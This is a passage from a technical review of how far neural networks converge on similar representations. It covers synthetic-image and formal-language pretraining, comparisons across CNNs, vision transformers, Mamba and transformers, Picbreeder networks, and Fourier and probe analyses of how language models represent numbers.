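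In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks to classify fractals. A program draws each fractal by repeatedly applying a few geometric transformations, and the choice of transformations defines its class, so nobody has to photograph or label anything. After further training on photographs, these networks did better than networks pretrained on ImageNet or Places in some tests but not all.

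In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) used contrastive learning on images generated by random processes. Some images consisted of overlapping random shapes, and others came from image generators with random weights. The learned features were useful for real photographs if the training images were varied and had some of the structure of natural images, even when they did not look realistic.

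*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on formal languages before training them on ordinary text. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. The models learned English more efficiently after training on languages with nested dependencies than after training on other formal languages. Attention heads that formed during the first phase remained important for the models' performance on tests of grammar, which suggests that the models reused some of the mechanisms they had learned from the formal languages.

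Lampinen and colleagues looked at representations more directly, although their transformers learned to classify strings rather than to predict text. Some were trained on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep, and others on English sentences generated by a small grammar. In both groups, a structural feature explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. This feature was nesting depth for brackets and the type of sentence structure for English. Just before the output, other features were strongest, such as the type of the first bracket or the identity of a noun. Comparing a model trained on brackets with one trained on text could therefore lead to different conclusions at different layers.

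Most of this evidence concerns transfer, which is how well a network performs on natural data after learning from synthetic data. Transfer is a poor measure of how similar two networks' representations are. Further training on photographs can change a network's representations a great deal, so the fractals may have supplied only a good starting point. Even if the weights stay frozen, a linear classifier can rely on only a few useful directions in the representation, so two networks can reach the same accuracy while representing most pictures differently.

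A direct test would train one set of networks on fractals or noise and another on photographs, with the same objective, architecture and number of steps. The researcher would then compare them layer by layer on the same held-out photographs and synthetic images, before any further training. The similarity between networks trained on photographs with different seeds would set the ceiling. An untrained baseline is especially important because Hermann and Lampinen found that random weights alone can preserve colour and some shape.

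If the networks trained on noise scored close to the ceiling in early layers and well above the untrained baseline, the statistics that noise shares with photographs, such as edges and overlapping surfaces, would be enough to produce the similarity. Real objects and people's choice of what to photograph would not be necessary. Some human influence would remain, because people designed the noise, sometimes to imitate known properties of photographs. The result would not show whether photographs produce the same representation through the same statistics.

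A low CKA score in later layers would be harder to interpret. The synthetic images might lack important content, such as animals or faces, or they might be less varied. They might also make some features harder to learn, which can by itself lower CKA. Adding one property at a time would help separate these explanations. A team could first increase the variety of shapes, then match how easily probes can decode each feature from an untrained network, and only then add rendered objects. If similarity rose only at the last step, missing content would be the most likely cause. Text can be controlled in a similar way, and a later section describes models trained on addition problems.

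## Changing the architecture and the learning procedure

A team can train on fractals instead of photographs without changing the network, but replacing a convolutional network with a transformer usually also changes the number of weights, the amount of computation, the best optimiser settings and the final accuracy. The team has to decide which of these to hold equal, and whichever it chooses, something else will vary.

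### What to hold equal

The easiest rule is to match the number of weights, but architectures differ greatly in how often they use each weight. For example, a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. On a 56 × 56 grid, it uses each weight 3,136 times per input, which takes about 116 million multiplications. A fully connected layer from 192 units to 192 units has the same number of weights but uses each one only once.

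Matching training computation requires a way to count it. Researchers who train language models often estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that this formula, with D counting images, did not hold across the networks they trained, and fitted C = m(ND)ⁿ instead. Even when computation is matched accurately, an architecture that needs less of it per example will be trained on more examples.

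Matching the networks' performance avoids comparing a good network with a bad one, which matters if better networks are more alike. But researchers then have to shrink the stronger architecture or stop its training early, and networks that score equally on one task may score differently on another.

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | Computation, accuracy |
| Training computation | Number of weights, number of examples seen, accuracy |
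| Performance on one task | Number of weights, length of training, performance on other tasks |

Optimiser settings raise the same problem as they did for objectives, since a recipe may favour the architecture it was developed for. If the budget allows, it seems best to train several sizes of each architecture, save copies throughout training, and apply all three rules to the same runs. A difference that appears under every rule is much more likely to come from the architecture than one that appears only between networks of equal size, which may just reflect unequal computation.

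### Different starting points in vision

Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 image classifiers from scratch, including ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, vision transformers and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. They trained them on ImageNet, on another collection of object photographs called EcoSet, and on smaller samples of both with as few as one picture per category. They then used linear regression to predict recordings from the primate visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT.

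ResNets and EfficientNets predicted the recordings relatively well even before training. ConvNeXts and vision transformers started lower and needed more data to start improving. With enough training, all the families reached similar scores. CORnet-S also did well with little data, but its advantage faded as the data increased. An architecture's built-in preference for certain solutions seems to matter most when there is too little data to determine the solution.

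The scores for the brain areas followed the curve

S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16),

with C in units of 10¹³ operations. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore closes about 31% of the remaining gap, but the score never exceeds 0.48. Agreement with primates' choices in an object-recognition test followed a different curve, which rises towards 1.

Gokce and Schrimpf attribute the early advantage of ResNets and EfficientNets to their fully convolutional design. However, ConvNeXts also consist largely of convolutions, and they started low. The ConvNeXts and vision transformers were trained with their designers' own recipes, while the other networks shared a common one. This difference in recipes can't explain a gap that exists before training, but it could explain part of the slower rise afterwards.

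The effect of the objective also depended on the architecture. A ResNet-50 approached its final score at a similar rate whether it trained with labels or with either of two self-supervised methods, but a small vision transformer needed far more steps with labels than with self-supervision. A factorial design can detect this kind of interaction, which a team that tested objectives only on ResNets would have missed.

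The study is good evidence that architecture affects how much data a network needs to reach a given score, but much weaker evidence that the architectures end up with the same representation. As in the DINOv3 experiment, agreement with brains is only indirect evidence of convergence between the networks themselves. The plateau at 0.48 weakens that evidence further, because much of the brain's response was not captured by any of the architectures.

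### Local and global features in cell images

Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, looked for differences between networks that perform about equally well. They compared four architectures:

- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of fully connected layers;
- a convolutional network (CNN);
- a vision transformer (ViT), which relates patches of the image to one another;
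- a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which breaks the image into waves and adjusts the slow ones, so each layer acts on the whole image at once.

Each network compressed an image into 16 numbers. Two decoders then used these numbers to reconstruct the image and to predict when in a sequence it was taken. The decoders had the same design for every architecture. One dataset contained 9,252 microscope images of gastruloids, colonies of human stem cells that mimic part of early embryonic development. The other contained 15,000 images of simulated tumours. The researchers trained four copies of each network, with different starting weights and different divisions of the data.

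All the networks had between 2.74 and 2.79 million weights, but their training times differed. The table gives the results for gastruloids. The accuracy column shows how well another classifier, given only the compressed images, could tell colonies with normal chromosomes from those with abnormal ones, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Architecture | Seconds per pass through the data | Balanced accuracy (± standard deviation) |
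|---|---|---|
| MLP | 14.3 | 0.59 ± 0.10 |
| CNN | 24.1 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| FNO | 64.4 | 0.69 ± 0.13 |
| ViT | 12.3 | 0.53 ± 0.20 |

The FNO's times partly reflect software that is poorly optimised for it, so they only roughly indicate how much computation it needs. The MLP and the ViT reconstructed images well but did worse at classification, so networks matched on one task can still perform unequally on another.

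To find out what the networks had learned, Evarts and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected its reconstruction. These were many small, scattered spots for the CNN and broad, continuous regions for the FNO. They also changed the compressed image along the directions most useful for classification. This produced mostly intricate local patterns in the CNN's reconstructions, while the FNO's changed in patterns arranged around the centre of the colony. The researchers conclude that the two architectures reach similar accuracy using features at different spatial scales.

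The conclusion is plausible, since we would expect this difference from the designs. But the evidence is pictures that the researchers interpreted by eye, and some of it might not depend on learning. An FNO layer spreads information across the whole image, so its maps could look broad even with random weights. The two best networks also classified the colonies only moderately well, so both may have missed most of what matters despite their "similar accuracy". A more direct test would predict the CNN's 16 numbers from the FNO's, and vice versa, then compare the results with those from the same test between copies of one architecture.

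The ViT's poor result is weak evidence about transformers in general. The model had only one transformer block and was trained on a small dataset, and transformers usually need more data.

### State-space models and transformers

Language models allow a larger change of architecture. When a transformer processes a word, its attention heads can use every earlier word. A *state-space model* such as Mamba instead compresses the earlier words into a running memory of fixed size. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the overall arrangement of these models' representations with smaller regions of it. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) tried to match individual features across the two architectures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language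 Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared different kinds of transformer and tried to move activations from one to another.

| Study | Main models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B | The Pile, a public collection, for both |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Pythia-70m and Mamba-130m | The Pile for both, with duplicates removed for Pythia |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5 | Each developer's own mixture |

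Pythia and Mamba also divide text into the same tokens and learn to predict the next one, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of architecture. But we can't tell from this comparison whether any similarity between them comes from the world or from the text they share.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that a single direction accounts for much of the variance in a transformer's representations, while the variance in state-space models is spread more evenly across directions. The clearest evidence that architecture is the cause comes from Jamba2, a model that alternates attention layers with state-space (Mamba) layers. The dominant direction became stronger after each attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that followed. Both kinds of layer were trained in the same network on the same text, so differences in training can't explain the pattern.

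The dominant direction did not seem to hold more factual information, which is another case of variance being a poor guide to information. Probes could read facts such as a person's occupation about equally well from both architectures, and removing the strongest directions reduced the probes' accuracy by similar amounts.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the models directly using CKA, on ordinary web text and on sentences that all express one kind of relation, such as which continent something belongs to. The average CKA was 0.52 on the web text and 0.78 within relations. The gap remained when they rescaled every direction to have the same variance (whitening). The nearest neighbours of individual tokens also matched closely across the models. Pythia reached this local match with Mamba about 4% of the way through training, but the overall arrangement of its representations took until about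 25% to settle.

The method can detect low similarity, as it did on general text. But repeated words probably make local agreement easier to find. The researchers recorded the representation of each fact at the last token of its answer, and many sentences about continents share an answer such as "Europe". Two models could group these sentences just by representing the word "Europe" consistently. Similarly, the nearest neighbours of one "the" may mostly be other instances of "the". Counting only neighbours that are different words would test whether the models represent meaning similarly.

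Whitening also raises the CKA expected by chance. By the formula of Shi and colleagues, it is roughly 0.2 for two whitened layers of about 2,000 units on 10,000 tokens. It could be higher within a relation, which probably has far fewer examples. The scores without whitening are less affected, so they are better evidence for the gap.

**Matching features.** Nagaraj and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one with 12,288 features for Mamba and used an existing one with 32,768 for Pythia. For 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, they recorded whether each feature was active, then found the best Pythia partner for every Mamba feature by the Jaccard score,

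J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active).

They counted a pair as aligned if J was above 0.35. By this standard, all but three of the Mamba features (99.98%) had a partner. They take this as preliminary support for universality, and suggest that the structure of language matters much more than the architecture.

The figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The best scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing this range. Even in the best pair, most of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one of them. The researchers also had no estimate of the score expected by chance, as they acknowledge.

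The J expected by chance could be high if some features are active very often. If a Pythia feature were active on every token, its J with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. A Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens would then have a "match" at 0.38, whatever it represented. The narrow range of scores makes this kind of effect worth checking for. If one or two Pythia features were the matches for thousands of Mamba features, the result would be almost no evidence of shared concepts. Shuffling the tokens would give a suitable threshold.

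The search also ran only from Mamba to Pythia. At least 20,480 of the Pythia features were not the best match for any Mamba feature, and some may have no counterpart. Nagaraj and colleagues report that the unmatched Mamba features responded to formatting, such as the headings at the end of Wikipedia articles. With only three examples, this pattern is at most an idea for further work.

**Moving activations between models.** Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert one model's activations into another's, then tested it on 20 new questions. A conversion succeeded if the result was closer to the target model's own representation of that question than to its representations of the other 19, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. Conversions between Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral succeeded for 45–50% of the questions, but conversions from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 succeeded for only 5%.

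Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral are all decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. FLAN-T5 has a separate encoder, which reads in both directions at once. This difference in architecture could explain the failure, but FLAN-T5 was also trained with a different objective and on different data. The similarity scores are inconclusive. CKA was lower for every pair that included FLAN-T5, but nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.10–0.40 for those pairs and 0.19–0.43 for the others.

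Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted converted activations into a model while it was generating text. He tested whether the text moved towards the original question, using activations from an unrelated question as a control. It did in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none of the control trials. It never did when Mistral was the target, although conversion to Mistral had worked as well as conversion to Phi-3.

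He concludes that transfer depends on architecture. But all three pairs in this last test were decoder-only transformers, so the type of architecture can't explain why one pair succeeded and two failed. Mistral's greater size or the choice of layer might explain it. The positive result is also fragile, because the 30 trials were 10 questions asked three times each, and the significance test treated them as independent. The experiment does show that one model's activations can be similar enough to another's to convert without being interchangeable in use, which is a reason for caution about similarity scores in general.

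### A theory for flexible networks

Why might different architectures learn similar representations at all? van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, propose that part of the answer lies in gradient descent. They divide a network at some layer into a lower part, which turns inputs into representations, and an upper part, which turns representations into outputs. They then follow two training examples, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and target outputs y₁ and y₂. The theory assumes that:

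- both parts of the network are smooth functions, and the two representations start close together, so straight-line approximations describe them well;
- the network learns by gradient descent on squared error;
- the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to adjust those approximations directly, without constraints from the architecture;
- the two representations move together or apart but do not rotate around each other.

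Two numbers then summarise the architecture. They are the effective learning rates of the lower and upper parts, 1/τₕ and 1/τᵧ, which the researchers fit to each network. If the initial weights are small, the distance r between the two representations ends up as

r² = √(τᵧ/τₕ) · ‖x₂ − x₁‖ · ‖y₂ − y₁‖.

Two examples with the same target end up with the same representation, however different the inputs are, because nearby representations can't change their outputs independently. If one example already has the right output, moving the second example's representation towards the first's corrects the second output too. Representations of examples with different targets have to move apart. But if the initial weights are large, the representations start far apart, so the upper part of the network can fit each one separately and their random initial arrangement largely remains.

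If the formula held for every pair of examples in a dataset, changing the architecture would multiply all the distances by the same factor, which would leave CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap unchanged. Networks with small initial weights would therefore converge on similar representations because they share the data, the targets and the learning rule.

The assumption of flexibility matters for XOR. The theory predicts that the two inputs with output 0 merge, and that the two with output 1 also merge. A 20-layer network merged both pairs, but a two-layer network merged only one, as does each of the two hand-built XOR networks in the previous section. If the hand-built networks had each merged both pairs, the CKA between them would have been 1 instead of 0.20.

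Van Rossem and Saxe also fitted the theory to networks with different connections and activation functions, and it closely matched their training on two examples. In the 20-layer network, it was accurate only in the later layers, where the representations start closest together. On MNIST digits, the correlation between predicted and observed distances was 0.703. It fell to 0.512 when pairs of the same digit were excluded, so the theory explains about a quarter of the variation in distances between different digits.

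Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets, and they say it leaves out the inductive biases of real architectures. It also predicts agreement about the targets as much as about the inputs, so it gives limited support to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is more useful as a reason to take the shared learning rule seriously as a cause of convergence.

### The same image from a different search

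Nearly every network discussed so far learned by gradient descent towards a fixed target. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared such networks with ones that people bred on a website called Picbreeder, where nobody set a final picture as the goal. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next set. It changed weights and added units and connections, so the networks grew over many generations.

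Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. A researcher can see everything the network does by running it on every pixel, and can also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture. Some units apply functions such as a sine wave or a bell curve. For example, a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate is the same on both sides of the centre, so any later unit that builds on it can inherit the symmetry.

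Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved networks into ordinary layered networks that perform the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train networks to reproduce the same pictures, including a skull. The outputs matched, but the hidden units differed greatly. In the evolved networks, units tended to correspond to meaningful parts or regularities of the picture, and changing a weight often varied the picture in a sensible way. The networks trained by gradient descent had what the researchers call a *fractured entangled representation*, which split one regularity across several unrelated pieces and mixed together things that should vary separately. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same contrast for a butterfly. The trained network drew it almost perfectly, but its hidden activity was asymmetric and full of fine detail that did not follow the butterfly's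 structure.

This is strong evidence that behaviour does not determine representation, because the comparison covers every pixel rather than a sample of test stimuli. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains the contrast by noting that two networks can match on everything we observe and still respond differently when someone changes their internal parts.

It is harder to say which part of the procedure was responsible, because the comparison changed much more than the optimiser. The evolved networks had no fixed goal, grew gradually, and depended on human taste at every step. Kumar and colleagues say that evolution towards a fixed target would probably produce the same disorder, and that other uses of gradient descent might avoid it. The next section describes more controlled changes of optimiser, in models that learn about numbers.

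Looking at one unit at a time can also mislead, because rotating a tidy representation would make every unit look like a mixture. Some of the apparent disorder could therefore come from the choice of units rather than from the representation as a whole. The effects of changing weights suggest that this choice doesn't explain all of it. To measure how much the representations themselves differ, a researcher could compute CKA and regression scores between each evolved network and several trained ones, using the scores between trained networks with different seeds as the ceiling.

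Later papers have tried to separate the causes. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only in a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. If so, the architecture was part of the problem in the original comparison. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models instead of people choosing the pictures. The one skull network it analysed was much less fractured than the network trained by gradient descent, but its units did not correspond neatly to features such as an opening mouth. Open-ended search may therefore produce some of the order without human taste, although one network isn't enough evidence to establish that.

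## Varying several factors: how language models represent numbers

Most of the experiments so far changed one factor, and each used its own measure, so the sizes of their effects are hard to compare. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the training text, the architecture, the optimiser and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. They studied how these changes affected one small feature, the way language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999.

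Fu and colleagues' standard model has about 300 million weights and trains on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. It uses the tokeniser from Meta's Llama 3 language model, which gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They analysed the *embeddings*, the 1,024-entry vectors that represent each token before the model takes any context into account.

### Spikes in the spectrum

Suppose we plot one entry of the embedding for every number from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform breaks the resulting curve into waves of different periods. A wave with period 10 has the same height at 7, 17 and 27, so it marks numbers with the same last digit. For a wave with frequency ν (one divided by its period), the transform is

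F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

where e(n) is the embedding of n and N = 1,000. The *power* at that frequency is ‖F(ν)‖², which adds up all 1,024 entries. A *spike* is a visible peak in power compared with neighbouring frequencies.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many pretrained models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found that all had the same 63 strongest frequencies, a structure they call "almost perfectly universal". They chose 63 because it was the highest cut-off that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of that choice. Tokens other than numbers did not show the same agreement.

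They also left out models with more than 30 billion weights, which excludes a known exception, OLMo 2 32B. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found little of the wave pattern in this model, although it got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

Fu and colleagues found the spikes in transformers, state-space models and older word embeddings. They found the spikes even without a model, by counting how often each number occurs in the training text. People probably write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 and 203, which would make the counts rise and fall with period 10. A spike in a model's embeddings may therefore show only that the model has learned which numbers are common.

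### Reading out remainders

A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read the remainder of n after division by T, written n mod T, from the embedding. For T = 10 this is the last digit. Fu and colleagues tested the probe on held-out numbers and report Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. At T = 10, the transformer's κ was 85%, meaning the probe got about 87% of last digits right. Gated DeltaNet, which compresses earlier text into a running memory much as Mamba does, scored 78%. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance, although its power at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. The raw number frequencies also scored at chance.

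The score measures whether the embeddings follow a simple pattern that extends to new numbers. Even when the score is low, a lookup table could recover the remainder, because every number has its own embedding.

Even then, a linear probe can miss information that another probe finds. The transformer scored 85.4% at T = 10 but only 63.5% at T = 5, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so converting the first probe's answers would have given an accuracy of at least 87% at T = 5. The linear probe probably missed this information because of the geometry. If the ten digits lie around a circle, 2 and 7 are on opposite sides, and a linear probe can't easily put them in one class without a separate wave with period 5.

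### Why a spike is not enough

Eight numbers and embeddings with a single entry are enough to show how the two tests can disagree.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

To find the power at period 2, we subtract the sum for the odd numbers from the sum for the even ones, square the result and divide by 8. For both networks this gives (−4)²/8 = 2, which is higher than the power at the neighbouring frequencies.

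In network 1, all the even numbers lie below 0.65 and all the odd ones above it, so a single cut separates them. In network 2, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut classifies more than five of the eight correctly. With a thousand numbers alternating in the same way, the best cut would classify 50.1% of them correctly.

Both networks follow a construction from Fu and colleagues' proof, e(n) = αr + βm, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers below n. α is 1 in both networks, and β is 0.1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Increasing β spreads out the numbers within each class without moving the class averages apart.

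The general result concerns Φ, the total power of all the waves that repeat every T numbers. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance between the class averages is exactly Φ/N, which is 2/8 = 0.25 in the example. What matters for a probe is how large this is compared with the variance within the classes. Let J be the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, and let w_min and w_max be the smallest and largest within-class variances along any direction. Then

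Φ / [(T − 1) N w_max] ≤ J ≤ Φ / (N w_min).

If w_max is much larger than w_min, J can take almost any value for the same power. The remainders are hard to read when the periodic signal lies along directions in which numbers of the same class differ a lot. In the LSTM, w_max was 8,569 times w_min, and J was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

The theorem has two parts. First, if Φ is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance. Second, Φ can be as large as we like while every linear probe stays as close to chance as we like.

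The first part is slightly too strong, because the proof covers only probes that rely on differences between class averages. If four even numbers had the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four odd numbers each had the value 0, both averages would be 0. A threshold of 0.5 would still classify seven of the eight numbers correctly.

The second part is about power, which a network can have at a given period without a visible spike there. With β = 2, network 2 becomes an ordinary number line (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). It has the same power at period 2 but no spike there.

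Random noise is a stronger reason to distrust spikes. Suppose the even numbers average −0.1 and the odd ones 0.1, with random variation of standard deviation 1 around each average. Over a thousand numbers, the expected power at period 2 is about 11 times the background, which is an obvious spike, but the best threshold for separating even from odd classifies only 54% of the numbers correctly. The spike is large because the Fourier transform adds up the small difference across all thousand numbers, but a probe has to classify each number on its own.

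### Editing the text

To find out which property of the text makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on several altered versions of the data:

- **Isolated numbers.** They divided each sequence into segments with at most k numbers and stopped the model from using information across segments. With k = 1, no number could influence how the model processed another.
- **Short contexts.** They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens. With two tokens, the model sees only the token before the one it has to predict.
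- **Swapped numbers.** They replaced the numbers in each sequence with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the collection. The numbers still followed one another realistically, but no longer had anything to do with the words around them.
- **Resampled numbers.** They replaced every number with a random draw, so each number stayed as common as before but its neighbours carried no information about it.

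| Training text | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8% |
| Resampled numbers | Chance |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every edit, including resampling. How often each number occurs is therefore enough to produce the spikes, while readable remainders depend on which words and numbers occur together. Karkada and colleagues similarly traced the circle of months to which words occur together.

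The model seems to learn from both words and other numbers. It scored 45.0% when it could use only the words around each number, 28.8% when the only useful context was other numbers, and 85.4% with both, about 12 points more than the sum. These 12 points are only a rough estimate of the apparent interaction, because isolating the numbers also shortened the context. Windows of 64 tokens lowered the score to 72.0% without any special treatment of numbers, so the shorter context may explain some of the fall to 45.0%.

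Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. Readable remainders may have helped, but resampling also removed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, such as which ones are large.

### Architecture and optimiser

Next, they kept the original text and changed the architecture and optimiser. AdamW is a standard optimiser for language models, and Muon is a newer one designed for a network's hidden layers.

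| Architecture | κ at T = 10 with Muon | κ at T = 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | Near chance |

The spectra were nearly the same for the first three architectures with either optimiser, but the probe scores differed. The transformer had the highest score with Muon and Mamba-2 had the highest with AdamW, so testing only one optimiser could have led to the wrong general conclusion about which architecture represents remainders best. AdamW updated the embeddings even in the Muon runs, so the optimiser used for the other layers must have affected the embeddings indirectly, through the training signal that reached them.

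The gaps of 3 to 13 points are harder to trust than the LSTM's failure. Each score averages 30 runs, but these appear to repeat the probe and not the language model's training, so they don't show how much the score would vary between training seeds. Each optimiser also used the same learning rate for every architecture, and that rate may have suited some architectures better than others.

The LSTM was also an imperfect match for the other models. It had 232 million weights compared with their roughly 318 million, used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and lacked their normalisation layers. Fu and colleagues argue that its failure comes from its architecture, not a lack of capacity, because an LSTM with 4 layers did no better or worse than one with 12. This is weak evidence, since testing a smaller model can't show that the larger one was large enough.

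A better test was to add *residual connections*, which skip over layers as in a ResNet. With them, the 12-layer LSTM reached 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10, and the ratio of w_max to w_min fell from 8,569 to 1,048. The lack of residual connections therefore explains much of the failure, although the LSTM still scored well below the transformer at T = 10. Older word embeddings trained on the same text scored 27–29%, so a model can learn something about remainders without a deep architecture.

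The spikes in the spectra change little with the architecture, the optimiser or most properties of the text, because a simple property of the text is enough to produce them. Whether a probe can read remainders from the same embeddings, however, depends on the text, the architecture and, apparently, the optimiser. Anyone who calls number representations "universal" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the spikes or the readable remainders.

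### Addition with one token or several

Models can learn remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, with two seeds for each optimiser.

In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokeniser split longer ones into groups of three. To add 456,789 and 123,456, the model has to produce the tokens 580 and 245. The last groups give 789 + 456 = 1,245, of which it writes 245 and carries 1. In general, each output token is

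cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1,000,

so the model has to work with remainders throughout. With both optimisers, the embeddings developed clear spikes and almost perfect scores for T = 2, 5 and 10.

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each took a single token. The answer never wraps around, and the model can get it right without using remainders. The spectra then varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained with one seed suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the model trained with the other never did. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar in a model trained from scratch on sums that fitted in one token. That model lacked the short-period waves and was less accurate than a pretrained one, but it reached perfect accuracy when it started with pretrained embeddings.

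The two versions also differ in how much the examples repeat. There are only about 500,000 single-token problems, and the models went through them roughly a thousand times. Another experiment kept the problems the same, with numbers of up to six digits, and changed only the tokeniser. A tokeniser that split numbers into groups of three digits again produced the spikes and readable remainders, and one that gave most numbers a single token produced neither. This is better evidence that tokenisation matters, although giving so many numbers their own token also leaves the model with far fewer examples of each token.

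The remainders that models learned also depended on the base of the number system. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned them mod 3, 5 and 15. Models trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues note that addition mod 10 splits into independent problems mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into problems mod 3 and mod 5, while addition mod 16 has no such split. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last digit of a base-16 sum still determines whether the sum is odd or even, so a model could still have benefited from learning remainders mod 2.

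These experiments are useful because they remove most human influence on the content of the data, since people don't choose which sums are correct. Base 10 and the grouping of digits into threes are still human choices, and models can converge strongly on a representation that depends on such conventions.

### Larger models and other layers

The models in the controlled runs were all about the same size and trained for the same fairly short time. Fu and colleagues also probed eight published models, five of which appear here.

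| Model | Weights | κ at T = 10 | κ at T = 3 | κ at T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8% | 34.3% | −7.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9% | 73.7% | −10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0% | 99.8% | −10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% |

GPT-2 is less than half the size of the controlled transformer but scored much higher at T = 10. The controlled models had probably not finished learning remainders, since the transformer's score rose smoothly throughout training. Some differences between architectures and optimisers might therefore shrink with more training, much as architecture mattered less with more data in Gokce and Schrimpf's vision models. Published Mamba models also scored 99.9% or more at T = 10, which is consistent with this.

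For T = 3 and T = 7, the larger models represented remainders that were not readable at all from GPT-2's embeddings. Size is not the only cause, because a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights scored 99.4% at T = 3, well above the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B.

All these probe scores come from embeddings, and the model might not use a remainder that a probe can read from them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so it could find the answer by moving six places around the circle. Instead, it seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

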